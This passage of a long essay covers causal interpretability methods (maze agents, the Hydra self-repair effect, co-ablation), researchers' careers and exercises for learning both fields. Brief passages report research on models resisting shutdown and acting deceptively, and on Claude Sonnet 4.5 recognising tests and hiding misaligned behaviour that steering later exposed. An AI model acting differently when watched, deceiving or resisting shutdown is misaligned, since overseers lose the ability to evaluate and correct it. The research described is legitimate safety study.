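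When the experimenters set the floor directly, A went to the end that matched it with probability 0.996 for one floor and 0.987 for the other, while B stayed close to chance (0.515 and 0.497). This showed that A was following the floor, after moving the pill had shown that it was mostly not following the pill.

In another experiment, they tested where an agent keeps information. A tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. An agent could store this cue internally, or it could walk along one wall and later turn towards whichever wall was nearer. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, both turned the right way at least 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still turned the right way with probability 0.996. The other did so with probability 0.107 after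 one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had been using its position as its memory. An interpretability researcher would probably have searched the activations for the cue, but this experiment showed where each agent kept it by changing the agent's position.

The experiment closest to incentive analysis uses a nested counterfactual, a method Déletang and colleagues credit to Carey, Langlois and colleagues. An agent had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed and could only be opened with a key. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Both nearly always got the reward. The experimenters tested whether the state of the door affected the reward through the key.

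Agent A picked up the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open. In the causal model fitted to its behaviour, it got the reward with probability 0.979 if it had to take the key and 0.497 if it could not. Combining these figures gives

closed door: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978

open door: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

The difference, 0.234, is the effect of the door through the key. For agent B, which took the key whether or not it needed it, the effect was 0.001.

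The 0.234 difference between the success rates with and without the key is an average over open and closed doors, and the key is useless when the door is open. If half the doors were open, the key's effect is about 0.47 with the door held closed and 0 with it held open. M's patching scores of 4 and 1 differed for the same reason.

### The Hydra experiment

McGrath and colleagues began with the practical aim of automating ablation studies. Ablating a component means overwriting its output, usually to see what the network can no longer do. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". As the outcome, they measured the logit of the token that the model ranked highest.

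They measured each layer's importance in two ways. To measure its direct effect, they put that layer's output alone through the model's final conversion into logits. To measure its total effect, they replaced the layer's output at the last position with its outputs from 15 other prompts and reran the later layers.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures were poorly correlated. One would have expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers.

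To find out why, they ablated one layer and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating the attention step in layer 18 made the attention step in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention steps hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the later MLPs had also been lowering the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

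They then repeated the procedure for every layer and prompt, and compared the ablated layer's direct effect with the summed response of all later components. A linear fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance. When a middle layer was ablated, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The hydra metaphor describes some layers better than others. Attention contributed a larger share of the response to ablations in early layers. At layer 23, where the statistics are strongest, almost all of the response came from MLPs suppressing the token less than they had before the ablation.

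Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. DeepMind trained its model without dropout and still observed self-repair. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could contribute to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails, but they label this a conjecture.

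### A direct effect without a total effect

Their toy model has an outside input u, a component x that copies it, and an output

y = x + f(x, u)

Here f stands for the later components that react to x. McGrath and colleagues asked which rules for f would leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to 0, and give two. With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f equals u. With erasure, f is always -x. Setting u to 2 gives the following results:

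| | Self-repair | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| y in the ordinary run | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 - 2 = 0 |
| y with x = 0, when f reacts | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| y with x = 0, when f keeps its ordinary value | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 - 2 = -2 |
| Total effect of setting x to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of setting x to 0 | -2 | -2 |

The indirect effect is +2 in both cases, so it cancels the direct effect exactly. A researcher who only ablates x would conclude that it does nothing, while one who only measures its direct contribution to the output would conclude that it matters a lot.

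The two rules also produce identical effects, even though they describe very different networks. The difference shows only in f itself. It goes from 0 to 2 under self-repair, when a dormant component switches on, and from -2 to 0 under erasure, when an active component stops.

One can also set x to 1, halfway between the two values. Under self-repair, f jumps to 2 at once, while under erasure it moves halfway, to -1. Later research on self-repair has largely been about which description fits real models.

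### What the DeepMind researchers reused

The maze study and the Hydra study use the same definition of a structural causal model, the same do-operator, and the same method of letting a change travel along only some paths. Both also rest on the view that observing a system is not enough to explain it. McGrath and colleagues included a short primer on causal inference, presumably because they expected many interpretability researchers to need one.

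The language model's architecture supplied the arrows in its causal graph, so the researchers did not have to discover them as they did in one of the earlier experiments. In that experiment, two agents always stepped left or right at the same time. One led, and the other copied it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise moved at random. From observation alone, each agent was equally likely to be the leader. When the experimenters pushed the red agent to the left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823.

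The researchers also no longer needed the adjustment formula, a standard tool of causal inference that they had used to separate the effect of the pill from that of the floor.

Language models posed problems that the mazes had not. The pill in a maze could only be on the left or the right, but a layer's output has no obvious alternative value. McGrath and colleagues replaced it with outputs from other prompts, and averaged over several replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

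They also had to deal with normalisation, a step in which the model divides the final sum by a measure of its size. The layers' contributions add up only if that divisor stays fixed. And they had to decide what counted as one component. They chose whole layers, which they admitted was probably too coarse.

### What later work found about self-repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the difference between the direct effect lost when a head is ablated and the resulting drop in the output logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

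Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair was simply an effect of normalisation. It occurred even when the removed head was in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no later component could respond to the change. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the model's makes the final vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the vector. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they warn against treating the figure as precise.

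The replacement value matters here too. On the tokens where one head contributed most, replacing its output with zeros shrank the divisor every time, while replacing it with the head's outputs from other text did so 91 per cent of the time.

They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that had been cancelling the head's output, as in the erasure rule. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and that some of it may be a by-product of pushing models into states that no input would produce.

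They also thought partial repair would seldom hide an important component from researchers looking for a circuit, though they allowed that it might on narrow tasks. The John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small is such a case. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name-mover heads changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

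Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component to any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate both with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows.

This ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell from 94 to about 40 per cent, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method requires someone to have already found the main heads.

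Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object to the idea that components switch on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at -1 it has the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

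contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of them. A negative slope means that the direction always counteracts the signal, so weakening the signal only reduces this counteraction. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting. The response was therefore gradual, as expected under the erasure rule, rather than the jump expected under the self-repair rule.

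Ahmad and colleagues may disagree with Gong and colleagues less than it seems. A component with own = 1 and γ = -1 contributes nothing at λ = 1, so ablating it in the intact model has no effect and it seems dormant. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. Gong and colleagues would correctly call it a backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would correctly call it a counterweight.

The straight lines are evidence against a component that stays off until a failure and then switches on fully. But they don't show that self-repair has only one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the lines hold only between λ = 1 and λ = -1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern.

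In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from a Pythia model one by one. As they did, backup components contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the predicted word did so less, until the suppression had almost vanished. A researcher who ablates a single component and finds no effect should therefore check what the later components did before concluding that the ablated one is unimportant.

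### Other researchers' careers

*Discovering Agents* shares authors with two 2023 papers on interpretability listed in dblp, a bibliography of computer science. Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar co-wrote one about grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. Kenton and Sebastian Farquhar co-wrote the other, about the difficulty of extracting a language model's knowledge without labelled examples.

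ML Anthology's page *Farquhar, Sebastian* also lists a paper on Tracr, a tool that compiles known programs into transformers. Farquhar had published his work on path-specific objectives the year before.

That makes three of the six *Discovering Agents* authors, a high share. But each of these papers also has an author from *The Hydra Effect*, and the Tracr paper has four. This looks more like colleagues joining one another's projects than three separate career changes. None of the three papers is mainly about mediation or causal diagrams, so they provide little evidence about whether causal modelling was the skill that helped.

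McGrath's move was also more gradual than his two papers on causal models suggest. In *Thomas McGrath*, a profile for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, he describes his time at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023. He evaluated reinforcement-learning agents there, but he also did interpretability research on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and published a study of its chess knowledge in 2022. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company he co-founded and where he is now chief scientist, he also founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He is the only person in this group whose later career is clearly in interpretability.

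Several people left incentive analysis for work outside both fields. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. Carey then studied causal models for a doctorate at Oxford. The MATS page *Ryan Carey* lists his current job as research manager and also mentions quantitative research at Optiver, a trading firm.

Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote early papers applying influence diagrams to AI safety, now works on deceptive alignment and AI control, according to MATS. Kenton has worked more recently on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. He and his colleagues report in a post that adding an opponent makes it harder for a model in training to fool the judge.

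Others, including Everitt and Jonathan Richens, continued to study agents. Alexis Bellot joined them from academic causal inference, where he had been a postdoctoral researcher with Elias Bareinboim at Columbia University. He works on methods that combine causality and machine learning.

Less is documented about the group's younger members. The 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues lists Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott at Imperial College London, James Fox at Oxford and Damiano Fornasiere at the University of Barcelona. The Causal Incentives list of papers includes work by Ward, MacDermott and Fox on deception, decision theory and games. It has no interpretability papers by any of the four, but it covers only the group's own output, so any they wrote elsewhere would not appear.

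A limited search found no clear case of an interpretability researcher moving into incentive analysis. The closest case is Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind, who has worked on both kinds of question. Foresight Institute's profile *Scott Emmons* mentions research on how human feedback can teach a system to deceive people who see less than it does, and on evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead. It does not mention causal diagrams or indicate which interest came first.

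The lack of cases may just reflect how small the field is. The tutorial lists 13 members of the working group, so an interpretability researcher who wanted to move would have had few places to go.

### DeepMind's interpretability team changes direction

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives self-repair as one reason that goal still seems far off, since it keeps researchers from getting clean information out of causal interventions. The team now chooses tasks that bear on a safety problem and can be measured on current models, and it tries the simplest methods first.

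The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda remarks that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been no use for this.

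The team lists five strengths that it thinks interpretability researchers can take to other safety problems:

- manipulating a model's internals
- investigating one behaviour in depth
- forming and testing hypotheses where nobody knows the right answer
- spotting what drove a model's behaviour in a particular case
- discovering things that nobody had thought to look for

On hypothesis testing, the paper argues that thinking through the confounders in an activation patching experiment is not very different from working out which precise edits to make to a prompt. It cites work by the same researchers on models that resist being shut down, in which they looked for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively.

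Such an experiment is much like moving the pill in the maze. Déletang and colleagues had already proposed applying their method to GPT-3, though they expected finding the right hypotheses to be harder. The experiment also resembles Shkolnikov's experiments, which changed what a lie would achieve. Interpretability researchers therefore seem well prepared for the experimental side of studying agents.

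The statement gives less reason to think they are prepared for incentive analysis itself. None of the five strengths involves drawing an influence diagram or proving anything from a missing arrow in one. The team was also assessing its own abilities while inviting others to follow it, and did not compare its members with researchers from other backgrounds. It concedes that the scientific habits it describes are hardly unique to interpretability.

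### How much the careers prove

Six people in these records worked on agents or incentives and then on interpretability: McGrath, Mikulik, Legg, Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar. That is too few to estimate how often such a move succeeds, and their cases are not independent, since they all worked at DeepMind and often on the same papers. The company could offer them large models, colleagues who already knew the methods, and a reason to switch as language models became more important. Any of these might explain the moves, even if shared mathematics played no part.

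Author lists also do not show who did what, so it is unclear whether Legg, who is listed on *Agent Incentives*, the maze study and *The Hydra Effect*, worked on the causal modelling in any of them. Matthew Rahtz and János Kramár contributed to *The Hydra Effect* without having worked on the maze study, so that experience was not required. People who publish in several areas of machine learning also tend to learn quickly, and they might have done equally well in interpretability after a few years of unrelated work.

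The reuse of definitions is better evidence than researchers' careers because readers can see it in the papers. McGrath and colleagues applied Pearl's total and direct effects to a language model, noticed that the two differed, and found self-repair by investigating why. This is good evidence that the concepts are useful in both fields, but not that knowing them from one field makes a person faster in the other. Showing that would also require information about people who tried to switch and gave up, whose attempts produced no papers.

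## Learning the second field and testing what carries over

Psychologists test whether skill carries over between subjects by teaching people to solve one problem, then checking whether this helps them solve another that has the same structure but a different subject. People often miss the connection on their own, and do much better once they are told the problems are related.

### What experiments on transfer have found

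Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they add up only at the tumour. Some of the students first read about a general who can't send his whole army down any one road to a fortress because the roads are mined. He sends small groups down different roads, and they converge on the fortress.

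Of the 47 students whom the experimenters told to try using the story, 76 per cent found at least part of the converging solution, compared with 8 per cent of the 50 who had read no story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story about equally well.

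In Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983, as summarised by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 per cent of people found the solution without a story, about 30 per cent found it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50 per cent found it after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) write that novices in subjects such as statistics and programming often use earlier examples as guides, but people rarely transfer a solution unprompted between subjects that look different.

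Someone who has read that a control incentive and a noising score use the same indirect effect has been told about one connection between the two fields, but they still have to notice every other connection themselves.

General rules seem to transfer better than single solutions. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught 347 adults and high-school students that large samples give better estimates than small ones. Without training, 42 per cent of answers to everyday problems used statistical reasoning. The share rose to 56 per cent after an abstract lesson about coloured gumballs in an urn, 54 per cent after three worked examples, and 64 per cent after both. The examples were about measurable things, such as sporting performance, but they helped just as much with questions of taste, such as which college to choose.

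The subject of a problem strongly affected whether people thought of statistics. They did so in 75 per cent of answers about obviously random events and 33 per cent of answers about personal judgements. Once they had thought of statistics, the subject made little difference to how well they used them. As in the tumour experiments, much of the difficulty was noticing that the idea applied.

Fong and colleagues also telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last. The callers pretended to be running an opinion poll about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share of statistical answers (roughly, that an exceptional year is partly luck) rose from 16 per cent at the start of the course to 37 per cent at the end. On a similar question the share rose from 50 to 70 per cent,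 but two others showed no improvement, and the researchers could not explain why.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci classify transfer by what people carry over and by how much the new situation differs from the old, for instance in subject, place, time and purpose. The telephone survey changed all four. Moving between incentive analysis and interpretability mainly changes the subject and the purpose, but it requires carrying over much more than one rule.

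Training can mislead people too. Fong and colleagues included seven problems where someone might wrongly complain that a sample was too small. On three of them, about 16 per cent of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10 per cent of untrained people.

The closest evidence about researchers comes from *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988). Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. Some questions required students to spot a confounded comparison. In one, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, although crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest similar cities. Psychology and medical students improved substantially on questions about statistics and research methods, while law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement.

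At the University of California, Los Angeles, the same researchers compared first-year with third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, first-years got 40.5 per cent of these questions right and third-years 64.2 per cent. In the branches closer to natural science, first-years got 47.4 per cent right and third-years 36.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues suggest that both kinds of psychologist learn the rules formally, but that social psychologists get more practice applying them to everyday events. This explanation is tentative, because each group had only 8 to 17 students. If it is right, knowing the definition of an indirect effect will help a newcomer less than having applied the concept to the new field's problems.

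Practice also seems to matter when people learn causal diagrams. In an experiment where undergraduates predicted the effects of policies, those who received a correct diagram did best on the immediate test. On a later text-only test, those who had practised drawing diagrams did best, even though they drew none then. Mason (2012), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, found that people did better on most tasks with a diagram of abstract variables than with a text or a diagram about a concrete situation. It therefore makes sense to practise the rules on diagrams labelled with letters before drawing a real system.

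None of these experiments tested people moving between incentive analysis and interpretability, so we can't use them to estimate how much time causal training saves. Most gave students short problems to solve alone, whereas a researcher has months, colleagues and a library. Fong and colleagues also avoided problems that almost no untrained person answers statistically. Proving a result from a missing arrow may be that sort of problem for somebody who has only patched networks, so a short lesson might not help them much.

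### From incentive analysis to networks

An incentive analyst can usually compute a nested counterfactual already. It is better to spend the time on what they lack:

1. Transformer internals. Take a small model and follow the vector at one word through the layers. In the workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, many were confused that the model predicts a next token at every position and not just the last, and discussing this took up much of the session. Their browser tool, PatchLens, lets a learner patch an activation by dragging it from one prompt to another, without writing code. In a study with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used it wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used a tool that explains the architecture. The comparison of what the two groups had learned was inconclusive, so PatchLens is a quick way to a first patch but has not been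 shown to teach more.

2. Experimental design. Begin with a patch whose result is known. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a patch with no effect is informative to a researcher, but that a learner can't tell it from a bad prompt or a broken tool. The next step is to reproduce the main heads of the John-and-Mary circuit by both noising and denoising, and only then to build new prompt pairs. Geiger's lecture slides treat the design of counterfactual inputs as a topic of its own, after mediation and causal abstraction, and give reading lists for those two.

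3. Statistics. Choose a new behaviour, and write down the prompts, the output measure and the number of components before running anything. Keep some prompts back for a final test. The learner should be able to say beforehand what result would make them drop the claim.

### From networks to incentive analysis

An interpretability researcher already knows how to intervene, but has to get used to a variable with no fixed equation:

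1. Decision nodes. Pick a familiar system and write down what it chooses, what it observes and what it is rewarded for. Draw the diagram yourself instead of copying a published one, and ask a colleague to question every missing arrow.

2. Optimal policies. If a system makes a yes-or-no decision after observing two yes-or-no variables, it can face four situations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies that involve no randomness. Calculate the expected utility of all 16. This takes a few minutes, and it shows when several policies are tied for best. PyCID, a Python library from the Causal Incentives group, can check the answers.

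3. Graphical proofs. Take ten small diagrams and decide which incentives each one admits. For every "possible", invent equations that produce the incentive. For every "no", show why no equations could. The Causal Incentives reading list starts with *The Book of Why*, moves on to a primer with plenty of exercises, and ends with chapters 1, 3 and 7 of Pearl's *Causality*. Someone who patches networks every day can probably start with the primer. Problems with several decisions should wait, because the single-decision criteria no longer apply.

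### Five diagnostic exercises

A learner should try these without notes before starting either sequence, since the mistakes show where to begin.

**Exercise 1 (the night shift).** A hospital system decides whether to open an extra ward. It earns 1 if it opens the ward on a busy night or keeps it closed on a quiet one, and 0 otherwise. It observes whether there is a queue at reception. A queue forms if the night is busy, reception is short-staffed, or both. Reception is short-staffed on half of all nights, whether or not they are busy. Would it help the system to observe the staffing as well?

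The diagram shows that it might help. Busyness and staffing both cause the queue, and the system observes whether there is a queue, so the path between busyness and staffing is open. Whether it does help depends on the model's numerical values.

Suppose 40 per cent of nights are busy. If the system observes only the queue, its best policy is to open the ward whenever there is a queue. This is right on busy nights (40 per cent) and on quiet nights with full staffing (30 per cent), so the system earns 0.7 on average. If it also observes the staffing, it is right on every fully staffed night (50 per cent). On short-staffed nights the queue doesn't indicate whether the night is busy, so the system keeps the ward closed and is right on another 30 per cent of nights. Observing the staffing therefore raises its average to 0.8, a gain of 0.1.

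If 60 per cent of nights are busy, the system earns 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 with the queue alone and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with both observations, so the second observation adds no value even though the diagram is the same.

**Exercise 2: the booking assistant.** An assistant recommends either a plane or a train. If it recommends the plane, the customer joins a loyalty scheme and the assistant earns 7. It would earn only 2 from the plane if the customer did not join. It earns 7 for recommending the train whether or not the customer is a member. The trained assistant always recommends the plane. Is there a control incentive on membership, and what happens if the company closes the scheme?

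Patching gives the wrong answer here. A control incentive has to be present under every optimal policy, and there isn't one because recommending the train is also optimal and its earnings don't depend on membership. Patching makes it look as if there is a strong incentive, because setting membership to the value it would have had under the train lowers the assistant's earnings from 7 to 2. If the plane earned 8 with membership, it would be the only optimal choice and the incentive would exist.

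If the scheme closes, the deployed assistant keeps recommending the plane and earns 2. After successful retraining with the scheme closed, it recommends the train and earns 7.

**Exercise 3 (the capped sum).** A network's output is the sum of two components, P and Q, capped at 4. Neither component affects the other. In the clean run, P = 3 and Q = 2. In the corrupted run, both are 0. How much of the behaviour is due to P?

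The clean output is 4 and the corrupted output is 0. Noising P leaves 2, so P scores 2/4 = 0.5. Denoising P gives 3, so it scores 0.75. Q scores 0.25 when noised and 0.5 when denoised. The noising scores add up to 0.75 and the denoising scores to 1.25. Neither total is 1, so the scores can't be read as shares of the behaviour. The right answer is to report both directions and explain that they differ because, with the cap, each component partly makes up for the loss of the other.

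**Exercise 4: the carry.** Geiger's slides give a causal model for adding two-digit numbers. It computes a carry from the units and adds it to the tens. If we replace the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. As printed, the model sets the carry to 1 when the units sum to more than 10. Suppose a network adds perfectly and we have located exactly where it represents the carry. What interchange intervention accuracy will the printed model get if all the digits are random?

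The printed model will get 91 per cent. Its rule should say "at least 10", and the printed version fails when the units of the source sum to exactly 10, as they do for 9 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits. With 17 + 25 as the base and 15 + 35 as the source, for example, the printed model predicts 32, while the network outputs 42. The mistake shows up in a list of the failed pairs but not in the average score.

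**Exercise 5.** A researcher patches 200 attention heads, and the best one scores 0.4. With shuffled labels, any particular head reaches 0.4 in one shuffle out of 1,000. When the researcher repeats the whole search on 50 shuffles, the best head reaches 0.4 in nine of them. How strong is the evidence for the winning head?

The evidence is weak, because the p-value for the whole search is (1 + 9) / (50 + 1), or about 0.20. The 0.001 figure would apply only to a head chosen in advance. If the 200 heads were independent, the probability that the best of them would reach 0.4 by chance would be 1 - 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, which agrees with nine in 50. The researcher should test the winning head on new prompts.

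The table lists a likely mistake from each side. These are guesses based on the habits of the two fields, so a supervisor should revise them after seeing what people write.

| Exercise | Likely mistake by an incentive analyst | Likely mistake by an interpretability researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | says that staffing has value, when the diagram shows only that it could | says that staffing is useless, because changing it would not change how busy the night is |
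| Booking assistant | expects the deployed assistant to switch as soon as the scheme closes | reports a control incentive because patching lowers earnings by 5 |
| Capped sum | stops after finding that P has some effect | reports the score from one direction as P's share |
| Carry | trusts the label "carry" and blames the network for the mismatches | accepts 91 per cent as a good score and does not look at the failures |
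| Best of 200 heads | counts 0.4 as an effect because it is not zero | reports p = 0.001 for the winning head |

### How a supervisor could measure transfer

Newcomers with causal training may learn quickly because of that training, or because they are able and used to research. To tell which, a supervisor needs to compare them with newcomers who are equally good at mathematics and programming and have as much research experience, but have not studied causal models. Both groups should get the same teaching, tasks and time.

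The supervisor should decide in advance what counts as a first correct result. For patching, it could be the noising and denoising scores of a known head, within a stated margin of error. For incentive analysis, it could be a complete table of possible incentives for an unfamiliar diagram, with an example or a proof for each entry.

Some tasks should use the shared mathematics, as the capped sum does, and others should not. Suppose incentive analysts take a median of 3 hours to get their first correct patching scores and the comparison group takes 5, but both groups take 8 hours on a task that is mostly statistics. The analysts were then faster only on the task where their training was relevant, which is good evidence of transfer. If they were 2 hours faster on both tasks, general ability would be a more likely explanation.

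Half of each group should get a hint that the task resembles one they may know from elsewhere. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint, part of their difficulty is in retrieving what they know. If incentive analysts beat the comparison group only when they get the hint, a short guide to the shared definitions might be enough. If the hint makes no difference and the analysts are no faster than the comparison group, they need to learn the method itself.

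The kinds of error people make can be more informative than their speed. The supervisor can count how often each mistake in the table occurs in each group. If incentive analysts treat a patching score of zero as proof of no effect more often than the comparison group does, their old training is hindering them, even if they finish sooner. The marker should not know who wrote each answer. In Fong and colleagues' first experiment, four people marked the same sample of answers and agreed exactly on 86 per cent of them. One of the four then marked the rest without knowing who had received which training.

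One test straight after the teaching is not enough. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that testing people immediately probably made their results look less dependent on the subject of the training. A second test some weeks later, preferably as part of ordinary project work, would show what people still use. Lehman and colleagues prepared two versions of their test so that nobody answered the same questions twice.

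The results must also include people who give up. At Michigan, weaker chemistry students were more likely to leave, which made the remaining third-years look slightly better than they should have. If somebody has no correct result after ten hours, the supervisor should record "more than ten hours" and compare medians.

A single research group will rarely have enough newcomers for a firm answer about speed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent level, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. That means about 16 people per group for a difference of one standard deviation, and about 64 for half a standard deviation. Several research groups would have to use the same tasks and pool their results. With three or four newcomers, a supervisor can still find out which mistakes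 each person makes and choose their next exercise accordingly.
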